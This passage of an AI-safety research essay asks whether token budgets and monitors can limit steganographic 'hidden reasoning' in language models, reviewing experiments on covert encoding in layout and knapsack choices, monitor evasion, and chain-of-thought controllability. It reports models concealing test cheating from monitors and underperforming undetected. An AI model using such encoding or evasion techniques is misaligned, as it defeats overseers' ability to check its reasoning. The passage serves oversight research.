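Suppose a developer rewrites traces as the model produces them and caps them at 2,000 tokens. For a model with a k of 50, the cap blocks this computation, which would need 2,500 tokens. A model with a k of 100 needs only 834 tokens, so the cap doesn't block it. Doubling k cuts the number of hidden bits required to a third, because the model does the first 100 steps from the prompt without writing anything. At a k of 200, the model can do the whole computation in one pass, and no token cap can block it.

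A developer would therefore have to measure k again for every new model and after any training that shortens traces. The result would be only a lower bound, because if a model can underperform without detection, as Astra did when testers asked it to, its k may be higher than the measured value.

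## Whether models can use the room they have

The capacity of a trace is only an upper bound on how much hidden reasoning a model can do in it. If a trace has room for 600 hidden bits but the model cannot compute with even ten of them, the trace is harmless, and a token budget that removes 500 of the bits adds no protection. The protection a budget adds therefore depends on how well models can reason in hidden text.

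The most direct test is by Schulz and colleagues, who compared hidden reasoning with the two simpler skills it combines, hidden messaging and openly encoded reasoning. They tried to produce all three through prompting, reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct examples.

### The design of the comparison

In the hidden-reasoning tests, the model answers an ordinary request while doing an unrelated calculation, such as following the ball in a shell game. It is given a code for recording the result of each step in arbitrary features of its answer, mostly the layout. The model puts the final result on a separate line at the end, which the researchers remove before a monitor reads the answer.

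In the messaging tests, the prompt supplies the values, so the model only has to record them. The tests of openly encoded reasoning include no ordinary request, and the model works through the calculation in words that appear unrelated to it.

The researchers switched off the models' reasoning traces and used the visible answers as cover text because models have little control over the wording of their traces. A failure in the traces might have shown only that the models could not follow the instructions.

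The monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 10 for content that seemed to serve an unrelated purpose, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or less as covert. At least 94% of ordinary answers scored that low, while in most control tests at most 4% of answers that openly displayed the values did. The monitor did not know the codes, and one that did could have read most of them directly.

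A model might also do the calculation in its activations and then write down the results, so correct hidden values alone do not prove hidden reasoning. The model's final answers must also be better than the ones it gives when it answers immediately.

### Results from prompting and reinforcement learning

Eight leading models received a description of the code and some worked examples, then had to track ten steps. Several could send messages both accurately and covertly. Gemini 3.5 Flash recorded 87% of the given values correctly, with an average suspicion score of 1.2. With hidden reasoning, essentially every combination of model and code was either inaccurate or conspicuous. In the shell game, no model did better with hidden reasoning than by answering immediately, and only GPT-5.5 improved with openly encoded reasoning. On the parity task, GPT-5.5 did slightly better with hidden reasoning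 in one code, getting 49 of 49 covert answers correct against 45 of 50 immediate ones, but its immediate score left little room for improvement.

When the models failed, the first few hidden values were right and the rest were no better than chance, whereas in messaging the values stayed accurate to the end. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models calculated the first few steps in their activations and wrote them down, but did not read them back to continue the calculation.

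Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, on a parity task of only five steps, rewarding accurate hidden values and penalizing suspicious text. The model learned openly encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging in about 100 training steps. After 760 training steps on hidden reasoning, it recorded only 69% of the values correctly. A model that got the first two of the five values right and guessed the other three would average 70%.

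Lack of room can't explain this failure. The hidden calculation needed at most five bits, and the cover texts were answers to problems from the same collection of algebra questions for which Llama-2's answers had an average entropy of 521 bits. The deduction for suspicious text can't explain it either, because it also applied in the messaging run.

The researchers also let the model design its own code, in case theirs were unsuitable. Within 140 steps, messaging and openly encoded reasoning both reached at least 98% accuracy. Hidden reasoning stayed between 54% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

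### Results from fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only after the model has produced it by chance. Fine-tuning avoids this because the examples already contain the correct hidden values. The researchers fine-tuned six models with 30 billion to 975 billion parameters on nine-step calculations. The table shows how many training steps each model took to record 95% of the values correctly.

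| Model | Running sum, messaging | Running sum, hidden reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
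| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The models that learned hidden reasoning needed 2.4 to 20 times as much training for it as for messaging. All six models learned openly encoded reasoning within 200 steps.

Two of the five failures are less informative than the other three. The researchers stopped Qwen's shell-game run and Inkling's only run after twice the training that messaging had needed. Every successful run took longer than that, so these two models might have succeeded with more training. The other three failed runs lasted about ten times as long as messaging had taken.

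Qwen's progress on the running sum was also uneven. It first got all nine values right in a test example at step 4,300. The share of examples with all nine right stayed below 10% until about step 9,500, then rose past 90% over about the next 900 steps. A developer who tested only for complete hidden calculations would have found almost none for most of the training.

The models that succeeded used codes that stored about one value per word, so nine intermediate results fitted into roughly ten words. Even a budget of 50 tokens would have left enough room. These codes relied on layout, so a rewriter that standardised the formatting would have been a much better defence.

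### A cover text full of arbitrary choices

Hidden reasoning became much easier when the researchers asked for a series of random attempts at a knapsack problem, followed by the best one found. In a knapsack problem, the aim is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. It doesn't matter which items the model tries in each attempt, so these choices can carry hidden values without affecting the quality of the answer.

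With 24 attempts and 24 steps of parity, GPT-5.5 recorded every hidden value correctly. Its final answers were right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered immediately. The other eight models in this test fell to chance before the end, most of them within a few steps.

On nine-step problems, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also went from chance to 100% in about 20 steps of reinforcement learning. This run rewarded the model for each correct hidden value, which is unrealistic because nobody would deliberately reward a model for the accuracy of its secret working. When only the final result was rewarded, the small model stayed at chance, but Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, about 11 times as large, reached 100% within 30 training steps. It also learned to record the intermediate values correctly without being rewarded for them. However, the prompt gave it the code, and its answers still had suspicion scores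 of about 4 when training ended.

GPT-5.5 used little of the available room when it succeeded. Each attempt involved five yes-or-no choices, so 24 attempts could hold 120 bits, and the hidden calculation used 24 of those bits. An attempt takes roughly 70 tokens to write out, so the model hid about 0.014 bits per token. At that rate, a 500-token cap would stop the hidden calculation after about seven steps, and it would also stop the model from finishing the attempts the user had asked for.

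Knapsack problems are a narrow case, but Schulz and colleagues point out that realistic agent transcripts contain many similar choices, such as what to name the variables in a program. They recommend that monitors examine these choices especially closely.

### Testing whether the model reads what it has hidden

The researchers checked whether the successful models used their hidden values by changing one value and letting the model continue. The error should carry over into every later value if the model reads its own text, but the later values should be correct if it recalculates everything from the prompt.

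In the two knapsack models trained by reinforcement learning, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error. In the fine-tuned Qwen model, only 2.5% did when the error was in the first position. The share rose to 45% for an error in the fourth position and to between 80% and 95% for errors after that. The model could apparently recalculate three or four steps in its activations but relied on the hidden text beyond that. This agrees with the failed runs, which also got only the first few values right.

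Other models gave less clear results. Nemotron-3-Super returned to the correct running sum in 43% of later values and followed the error in 28%, and the rest fitted neither. These averages give most weight to early errors, because an error in the first of nine positions is followed by eight values and an error in the eighth by only one. Errors in the first four positions account for 26 of the 36 later values, and a model can correct those errors most easily without reading its text.

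Schulz and colleagues consider this good but not conclusive evidence that the successful models reasoned through their hidden text. Changing a value puts a model in an unfamiliar situation, so the test shows which source the model follows when two disagree, but not that it needed the text when no value had been changed.

### Why the combination is harder than its parts

The models learned messaging and openly encoded reasoning easily, so neither skill alone can be the obstacle. Schulz and colleagues therefore suspect that hidden reasoning gives a single forward pass too much to do, because the pass has to calculate and continue the cover text at once. Messaging requires no calculation, and openly encoded reasoning has no cover text to continue.

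The knapsack results fit this explanation. The ordinary request doesn't determine which items to try, so the model has no other work to do at those tokens. But the researchers did not design their experiments to test this explanation, and they present it as a hypothesis.

If this is right, hidden reasoning should be easier for deeper models. More layers would let a model do more of these jobs in one pass, just as they let it do more steps of a calculation without writing them down. Extra depth would then increase the number of hidden bits a model can use and reduce the number it needs.

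### How far the results can be trusted

The experiments test whether models can learn hidden reasoning under favourable conditions, and provide little evidence about how likely it is to arise by accident. The models were explicitly instructed or trained to do it, received frequent feedback, and faced only simple calculations. Their failures are reassuring because ordinary training offers much less help.

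Schulz and colleagues admit two weaknesses that may have led them to underestimate what models can do. First, their codes might be unusually hard to learn, and another code might be as convenient as the knapsack choices but work in any text. They think this unlikely, since the model did not find such a code when it could design its own. Second, they applied the strongest methods mainly to small and medium-sized models because they lacked the means to train leading ones. They tested GPT-5.5 only with prompts and did not test GPT-6 Astra, which can do far more without writing out its reasoning.

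The results on model size are mixed. In the prompting and reinforcement-learning experiments with knapsack problems, only the more capable model succeeded. In the fine-tuning experiments, Inkling, the largest of the six models, ended its short run at 36% accuracy, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The smaller Inkling-Small learned both tasks.

### Two earlier demonstrations

In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could send hidden messages. They also asked GPT-4.5 to keep track of a direction through 3 to 12 moves while hiding its reasoning. The model was right 75.6% and 75.5% of the time with two subtle codes, compared with 72.1% without a code. They interpreted the difference as an early sign of hidden reasoning.

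Schulz and colleagues tried to reproduce this. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, so they used seven models of similar ability. The instructions for the codes also explained the hidden task more fully than the ordinary prompt did. Adding that explanation to the ordinary prompt, without asking for any code, raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the seven models. The explanation accounted for the whole advantage of one code.

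With the other code, two models kept advantages of 3.7 and 5.3 points in a larger test with about 1,000 examples for each sequence length. Yet their texts did not contain the hidden values. Decoding the texts gave results at or below chance, and answers with better-encoded text were no more likely to be right. Extra writing time didn't explain the gain either, since a model that wrote a full ordinary answer first did no better than one that answered at once. The researchers suspect that trying to encode something in every sentence makes the model go through the moves one by one in its activations, but they did not test this.

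In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues gave stronger evidence that models use a code, though their models did not disguise it. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on small reasoning tasks, penalizing it whenever certain words or symbols appeared in its trace. In one task, the model had to follow a coin through a series of flips without writing "heads" or "tails". In successful runs, it replaced the two words with arbitrary letters and kept reasoning in the same way.

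The model used the letters to do the calculation. Its accuracy was normally 98%, but fell to about 55% when the researchers began its trace with a fixed letter for the first flip, whatever the true result. That is about what we would expect if the model trusted a letter that was right half the time. In another task, the model learned to replace the names of people in a story, including names that had never been penalised in training.

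Skaf and colleagues call this reasoning steganographic because their monitor missed it, but the monitor only searched for forbidden strings. A person reading the trace would still see a list of coin flips with letters in place of the results, so the model had learned to encode its reasoning openly.

The experiment shows that penalizing the content of a trace can lead a model to reason in a code without being told to hide its reasoning. A token budget would not prevent this substitution, because a letter takes no more room than the word it replaces.

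### Control over longer traces

Schulz and colleagues' models hid values in their answers. To hide them in a reasoning trace, a model also needs control over how it writes the trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, describes tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem with a rule for the trace, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lower-case letters. The leading models followed the rule in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often remarked in the trace that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it.

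Models had less control over their reasoning traces when they reasoned for longer. In one small open model, control also fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Larger models had somewhat better control, and telling a model that someone was monitoring it helped slightly. OpenAI notes that following a user's instruction is only a proxy for the main concern, whether a model with its own goals could shape its trace to avoid detection.

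According to 凤凰网, more recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute found that newer models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, but have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Training can increase a model's control over its reasoning trace. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason in the voices of different characters, which also made it better at following unrelated rules for its trace. It still followed those rules less often in longer traces, where its advantage over the original model also shrank. They describe achieving high control in long traces as an open challenge. They sorted the traces by length after the model had written them,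 so the longer traces may have come from harder questions, which could account for part of the decline.

Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that many failures happen at the very start of the trace, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that models get worse at following instructions as they go on. For rules that a single word can break, about 98% of the failed traces broke the rule with the first word. Qwen3-32B began its traces with "Okay" more than 99% of the time, even with instructions that ruled it out. Blocking the usual openings raised its average compliance from 8% to 25%, and adding an example in the prompt raised it to 49%. When the researchers supplied a suitable beginning, models could often continue in the same way.

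This suggests that some models have more control than the March tests showed. But most of the improvement came in tasks where the model had to add something to its trace or change its style. The results were different when the model had to leave something out, and models that were good at this tended to be worse at the other tasks. Hidden reasoning needs both abilities, since the model has to place its code in the text and keep the real subject out of it.

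The evidence about training has also become less reassuring. Pachocki and colleagues reported in November 2026 that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its traces, so the fall in control that OpenAI saw in one small model is not a general rule.

### What a shorter trace changes

A token budget reduces the room for hidden bits, but it also shortens the text that the model has to control. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of keeping control through each 100 tokens, and that these chances are independent. It then keeps control throughout a trace of n tokens with probability

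0.9^(n/100).

At the 1.24 bits per token measured in QwQ-32B's reasoning, a cut from 5,000 tokens to 500 has these effects:

| | 5,000 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum hidden bits | 6,200 | 620 |
| Chance of control throughout | 0.5% | 59% |

The budget removes nine-tenths of the room for hidden reasoning but makes full control more than 100 times as likely. If the hidden calculation needs only 24 bits, as GPT-5.5's did, the remaining room is enough, so the budget helps the model.

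The 90% figure is invented, and Van Deventer and colleagues' results suggest that failures are not spread evenly over a trace. If most failures occur at the first word, a short trace is hardly easier to control than a long one. The estimate also treats the two parts of hidden reasoning alike. A model that can hide its calculation in 500 tokens can do so in the first 500 tokens of a longer trace and then stop using the code, but it must keep the real subject hidden for the whole trace. A short trace should therefore help the model mainly by giving it fewer opportunities to reveal the subject.

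Yong and colleagues found some support for this in tests that gave a model a secret task alongside its official one. When the secret task required written reasoning, most of the traces that concealed it were short. When the model could do the secret task without writing, it often didn't mention the task in long traces either, but this is a case of latent computation rather than hidden reasoning.

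None of these experiments varied a token budget while measuring hidden reasoning, and no published study appears to have done so. Schulz and colleagues used fixed limits, such as 1,024 tokens for most of their reinforcement learning. When Qwen was fine-tuned on the running sum, the limit was 768 tokens for messaging and 1,536 for hidden reasoning, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the limit. The replication of Zolkowski and colleagues' test varied the number of hidden steps, not the token budget. OpenAI varied the amount of reasoning but measured only whether models followed rules.

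The knapsack task would suit such an experiment. Researchers could keep the hidden calculation at 24 steps and reduce the budget so that the model has room for 24, 12 or 6 attempts. With five free choices in each attempt, even six attempts offer 30 bits, enough for every intermediate result. If accuracy at 12 attempts fell to what the model achieves when it answers immediately, the limit would be the model's skill, and a budget could prevent the hidden calculation even while the trace still had enough capacity for it. If the model instead learned to store several results in each attempt, the smaller budget would have led it to use more of the available capacity.

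## What a short budget costs in accuracy and oversight

The fifth premise of the case for a token budget is that honest work still fits within it. The model needs enough tokens to reach correct answers and to show its reasoning to the monitor, which can judge only what the model writes. A budget could be large enough for correct answers but too small for the monitor to check the reasoning behind them.

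### How developers enforce a limit

The simplest method is to state the limit in the prompt, but models often exceed it. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, asked seven open models to reason for no more than 8,000 tokens before answering programming questions. The share of traces over 8,000 tokens fell from 36% to 22% for OLMo3-7B. Most of the other models changed much less, and one did worse with the instruction than without it. Two vaguer prompts that discouraged long reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B by 17 to 19 percentage points, even though it had rarely run out of tokens without them. An instruction therefore doesn't set the fixed n that the second premise requires.

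Forcing the trace to end is more reliable. The system counts the tokens and, at the limit, inserts the marker that closes the reasoning, so the model has to start its answer. This limits only the text before the marker. In the tests by Twist and colleagues, each model could write 32,000 tokens in total, so a model stopped after 4,000 tokens of reasoning had 28,000 left for its answer. They note that a model may write reasoning-like text in its answer even when its trace is switched off. At the 1.24 bits per token that Zhao and colleagues measured in QwQ-32B's reasoning, 28,000 tokens could hold almost 35,000 hidden bits, so an overseer who wants to limit hidden bits has to cap the answer as well.

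The effect of a length penalty in training depends on its size. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 for every token. Its traces became much shorter, but it made many more mistakes on four sets of arithmetic word problems.

| Problems | Before training | After 30 steps | After 50 steps |
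|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9%, 78.4 tokens | 41.6%, 48.2 tokens | 35.6%, 29.4 tokens |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3%, 97.3 tokens | 12.2%, 59.7 tokens | 8.1%, 39.5 tokens |
| MultiArith | 97.8%, 41.3 tokens | 92.2%, 27.7 tokens | 83.9%, 17.7 tokens |
| SVAMP | 64.3%, 40.1 tokens | 60.7%, 25.7 tokens | 54.3%, 16.6 tokens |

Accuracy fell because the reward favored shorter traces even when they led to more wrong answers. On GSM8K, the original model would have earned 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4, or about 0.15 per problem. After 50 steps it would have earned 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4, or about 0.21. Using 49 fewer tokens raised the reward more than the drop in accuracy lowered it. A smaller length penalty, or one that applied only to correct answers, would have weakened the incentive to give up accuracy for brevity. The original traces were also short, so the model had little filler to remove.

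### How many tokens honest work needs

For some tasks, theory gives a minimum trace length. The simplified transformer in *Reasoning about Reasoning* can use only an *a*-bit summary of the earlier text, plus a fixed number of tokens it looks up there. Among more than 2^*a* different beginnings of a problem, at least two must produce the same summary. If the looked-up tokens also match, the model can't distinguish them, even if the rest of the problem makes their correct answers different. Writing a trace lets the model use more of the input. But the proof shows that if the trace is too short, the two cases look identical at every step, so the model writes the same trace and gives the same answer to both.

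The minimum number of tokens therefore grows in proportion to input size for three tasks: deciding whether a list contains more ones than zeros, finding three numbers that add to zero in modular arithmetic, and finding a route through a network. Other tasks need fewer tokens. For example, a model can follow a chain of references through a table with one token per reference, however large the table is.

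The paper also tests word limits on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, with problems of 5 to 101 items. The researchers switched off its built-in reasoning and told it to reason in its answer in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On the number-matching and route-finding tasks, 50 and 100 words gave only part of the benefit of unrestricted reasoning, while 200 words gave nearly perfect accuracy even at 101 items. The model's built-in reasoning used more tokens than that, so a budget could remove some of it without lowering accuracy. But if the number of words needed grows in proportion to the input, a problem ten times as large would take about 2,000 words, and any fixed budget would eventually be too small.

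In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) forced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to stop reasoning after 256 to 4,096 tokens and looked for the smallest budget that preserved 95% of its uncapped accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems. For grade-school problems and the competition problems in MATH-500, 256 tokens were enough. The true minimum may be lower, because they tried no smaller budget. It may also be higher, because the model could write thousands more tokens after the end-of-reasoning marker and finish its calculation there. The MATH-500 estimate is particularly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

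No budget that Oladri and colleagues tested was sufficient for AIME problems. Without a cap, 56.5% of the traces ended on their own, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5% of those gave the right answer. The other 43.5% were still running at 10,000 tokens, and only 11.5% of them were right. Even a cap of 4,096 tokens cuts off many of the traces that would have succeeded, which is a more likely reason that no budget was sufficient than the one the researchers give. They blame the unfinished traces, but those lower the uncapped accuracy too.

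A cap can also improve accuracy by stopping a model that is stuck. In the programming tests, 94% of the traces that used all 32,000 tokens without reaching an answer contained a long repeating loop. A moderate cap raised the accuracy of one model, CodeReason-7B, by almost 20 percentage points. Cutting off a loop removes no useful reasoning, but it also removes few hidden bits, because repetitive text has almost no entropy. A cap could reduce accuracy more for stronger models on harder problems. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 25 and 30 points on two sets of difficult programming problems, and its accuracy often kept improving as the cap rose.

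The table below shows how many hidden bits fit into traces just long enough for some of this work. It uses QwQ-32B's 1.24 bits per token and the 0.012 bits per token that survived rewriting in Roger and Greenblatt's tests, and assumes 200 words are about 270 tokens.

| Honest work | Tokens | Hidden bits, unaltered | Hidden bits, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 256 | 317 | 3 |
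| Number matching with 101 items | 270 | 335 | 3 |
| AIME problem, average completed trace | 4,100 | 5,084 | 49 |

The earlier example of 200 dependent steps with a 10-bit state needs 240 hidden bits if the model can do eight steps per forward pass. Even the shortest of these traces can hold that many without rewriting. With rewriting, the 4,100-token trace can hold the 30 bits needed at 50 steps per pass, but not the 90 bits needed at 20. The fifth premise can therefore hold for a model's easy work but fail for its hard work.

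### What monitors gain from length

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied how trace length affects oversight. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating. This depends on both the trace and the monitor, so an honest trace in French is no use to a monitor that can't read French.

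Researchers used three kinds of test. In an intervention test, they changed the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. In a process test, experts listed every known way to solve a problem, and the monitor had to find evidence of one of them in the traces of correct solutions. In an outcome test, the result showed what the model had done. For example, if the model's program passed tests that no legitimate program could pass, the model must have tampered with the tests.

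The main measure is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 80% of cheats and clears 90% of honest traces scores 0.72. One that guesses scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Unlike some common measures, this score doesn't change just because one model cheats more often than another, so it can be used to compare models. Process tests have no reliable negative cases, so their score is the true positive rate.

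Intervention tests need to adjust for the chance that a model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it chooses that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must have caused at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the answers that match the hint. A monitor that flags at least 71% of those answers gets the maximum sensitivity score.

Longer traces were generally easier to monitor across models and reasoning-effort settings. Monitorability was quite low when the monitor saw only short traces or only the model's actions. During the training of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability tended to rise and fall with the amount of reasoning.

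Guan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Instead of running a large model at low reasoning effort, a developer can often run a smaller one at higher effort with little or no loss of ability. The smaller model writes down more of its reasoning and is easier to monitor, but it uses more compute in total. The researchers call the small loss of ability a "monitorability tax". A tight token budget gives a developer a reason to do the opposite and choose a larger model that can manage with a short trace. Such a model can probably also do more steps per forward pass, so it needs fewer hidden bits for the same computation.

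These comparisons don't prove that cutting a trace makes it harder to monitor. A higher effort setting can change how a model approaches a task as well as how much it writes. The monitors were also all OpenAI models, which may have made OpenAI's traces easier for them to read.

### Length and disclosure

In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied length more directly. They tested one model, Qwen3-4B, with four methods meant to shorten its reasoning and four meant to extend it. The model answered multiple-choice questions that contained misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer or an apparent leak of restricted information. The researchers then compared the average output length under each method with the model's behaviour.

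| Measure | Correlation with output length |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.777 |
| Mentioning the cue but keeping the original answer | 0.732 |
| Mentioning the cue at all | 0.629 |
| Switching to the wrong answer that the cue suggested | −0.531 |
| Switching without mentioning the cue | −0.630 |

The monitor also missed longer outputs less often. These results suggest that brevity makes a model easier to mislead and less open about what misled it. But the evidence is weak if each method contributes only one data point. With eight points and no real relationship, a correlation of at least 0.63, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in ten.

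The monitor's results are even harder to interpret because it flagged so many honest traces. Yang and colleagues estimate that in the main tests of Qwen3-4B, the model kept its original answer but was flagged anyway in about 49% of cases. Such a monitor would leave few traces unflagged, whatever their length.

A long trace may also mention a cue only because it mentions more things. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) acknowledges that its own measure has this kind of weakness, since a model could get a perfect score by naming every feature of the prompt as an influence. The paper also finds that monitoring can fail on tasks the model can't do without written reasoning. A budget long enough for the model to do the task honestly therefore doesn't guarantee that a monitor will get the information it needs.

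### How a length penalty encourages shorthand

A length penalty rewards a model for putting more meaning into each token. Suppose a trace about a shell game contains the sentence "The second and third cups changed places, so the ball is now under the third cup." This takes about 18 tokens, but the model's later forward passes may need only "3". Under Xie and colleagues' penalty of 0.005 per token, the shorter version gets a reward 0.085 higher, as long as the answer stays correct. Training then favours further cuts, and the model can drop connecting words, then the names of things, then any intermediate result that it can recalculate in its activations.

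The monitor needs many of those words to interpret "3" as a position rather than a count, and to check the step. The model can do without them because it writes and reads the trace with the same weights. Guan and colleagues argue that natural language is not maximally compressed, so training under length limits could move traces towards a more efficient language. They add that a model's maximum text length can create the same incentive without an explicit length penalty.

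Shorthand could also let each token carry more hidden information, since denser text may have more entropy per token and a monitor may be less likely to flag odd phrasing when it is common. But *PEAR* found that shorter traces tend to have lower entropy per token, which suggests that each token could carry less, so the overall effect is unclear.

Short text can be easy to read. "12 × 7 = 84, minus 9 is 75" includes everything a monitor needs, and when Zhao and colleagues used single tokens for common phrases, the traces stayed fully readable. A short trace becomes a problem when it omits steps or expresses them in a form that people cannot understand. A monitor can notice unreadable text, but a missing step may leave no sign. The steganographic gap can help distinguish private shorthand from text that is merely terse, which should help a trusted model about as much as it helps the original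 model.

Developers can reduce the incentive for shorthand by charging for something other than length. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, compare a length penalty to a "flat tax", because it charges the same for a necessary step as for filler. They define the cost of a trace Z as

C(Z) = −log Q(z₁) − log Q(z₂ | z₁) − …,

where Q is the probability that a separate, unchanging language model gives to each token. If Q treats all V tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely, each costs log V, and the total is simply a length penalty. With a real language model, predictable words cost very little and surprising ones cost a lot. Ordinary connecting words are then cheap, while private shorthand is expensive.

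In the small model DeepScaleR-1.5B, this method shortened traces by about 24% and raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. A length-based method compressed the traces strongly but lost 13.8 points on the 2024 AIME problems. C(Z) also limits hidden bits directly, because its average, with base-2 logarithms, is at least the entropy of the traces, which is the most bits they can hide. However, Massoli and colleagues did not test monitoring or hidden reasoning, and a model could still lower C(Z) by moving steps into its activations.

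### Repairing compressed traces

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) treat the effect of compression as damage that further training can repair. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, for 200 steps with a length penalty tied to correct answers. A second model then rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is how fully the trace contains the necessary reasoning. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a trace with a legibility of 4 and a coverage of 3 scores √(4 × 3), or about 3.46.

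| Questions | Original score | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | Loss later recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| AIME mathematics | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, mixed subjects | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |

The losses are modest, and most compressed traces evidently remained readable. The researchers describe the damage mainly as lost coverage, so the penalty seems to have made the model omit reasoning more than write it in a private language.

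To repair the traces, the training sampled several traces and outputs for each prompt and rewarded each trace for predicting its own output better than the others did. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and an average of 0.2 across all the traces, its own trace makes it four times as likely, or two bits of information. A secret codeword could earn this reward as easily as a clear sentence, so the training also penalised changes in the output that a given trace leads to. This discourages the model from giving words new meanings.

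On the science questions, the model recovered more than half of the lost monitorability while adding back only a fifth of the tokens it had saved. The length penalty must therefore have removed some especially useful text, which the model could restore with few tokens. On AIME problems, it added back 27.5% of the saved tokens and recovered 23.6% of the lost monitorability, no better than if monitorability depended on length alone. Hard problems may offer fewer ways to restore monitorability with few tokens.

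Longer traces aren't always easier to monitor. In another experiment, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and conceal it from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of its cheats at first, 37.4% after the repair training, and 3.9% after training that only rewarded longer traces. The two kinds of training produced traces of almost the same average length. Extra length might help more for models trained with a length penalty, since this one had learned to conceal its cheating under pressure from a monitor.

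### A hard cap without a penalty

Developers could avoid the incentive for shorthand by training without length pressure and imposing a hard cap only when the model is in use, which leaves the weights unchanged. If the system cuts the trace off and the prompt doesn't mention the limit, the model writes the same text up to that point as it would have without the cap. The carrying rate also stays the same, so the hidden bits in the trace fall roughly in proportion to its length.

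The evidence on accuracy supports this approach for routine tasks. Twist et al. and Oladri et al. capped reasoning in already trained models, many of which kept their accuracy when stopped early. On difficult problems, the same caps removed reasoning that the models needed.

The approach is less convincing for oversight, because the monitor loses everything the model would have written after the cap. Suppose a model would state a harmful plan at token 3,000, but the cap stops its reasoning at token 1,000. The cap prevents the plan if the model needed the missing reasoning to form it, but only hides the plan from the monitor if the model can work it out in its activations.

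Training pressure probably doesn't explain the whole link between brevity and concealment, because at least two of the shortening methods that Yang and colleagues used, Chain-of-Draft and TALE-EP, work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. However, asking for brevity changes what a model writes from the start, unlike cutting off its trace with a hard cap. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues tested how well monitors handle traces cut off this way.

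It may also be hard to keep a cap from influencing training. A developer who chooses between models by their scores under a cap will favour those that do more with fewer tokens. If the developer then trains the next model on successful capped traces, short reasoning will be overrepresented in its training data. This can push models toward shorter reasoning even though no reward penalises length.

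Guan and colleagues recovered some of the missing evidence by asking models follow-up questions after a task and showing the monitor the new reasoning, which made many of the models' actions easier to monitor. The extra tokens come too late to help the model with that task, but they give it more room for hidden bits if the conversation continues and the model can reread them.

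## Many short traces add up

A token budget applies to a single trace, but an AI agent, which is a model that works over many turns and uses tools to run programs or search the web, for example, may write thousands of traces during one task. In each turn it writes a trace, takes an action and receives the result. If the agent can read hidden bits from earlier turns, it can spread a hidden computation over the whole task without writing a long trace.

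### What survives from one turn to the next

Using a model doesn't change its weights, so the model itself retains no information between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that any information from an earlier call has to be in the new prompt. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes three places where a product can hold information: the weights, the current prompt, and outside stores such as logs and documents, from which the software copies selected text back into prompts. Hidden bits can accumulate in the prompt and in the outside stores. They disappear if the software discards the trace and nothing else from that turn reaches a later prompt.

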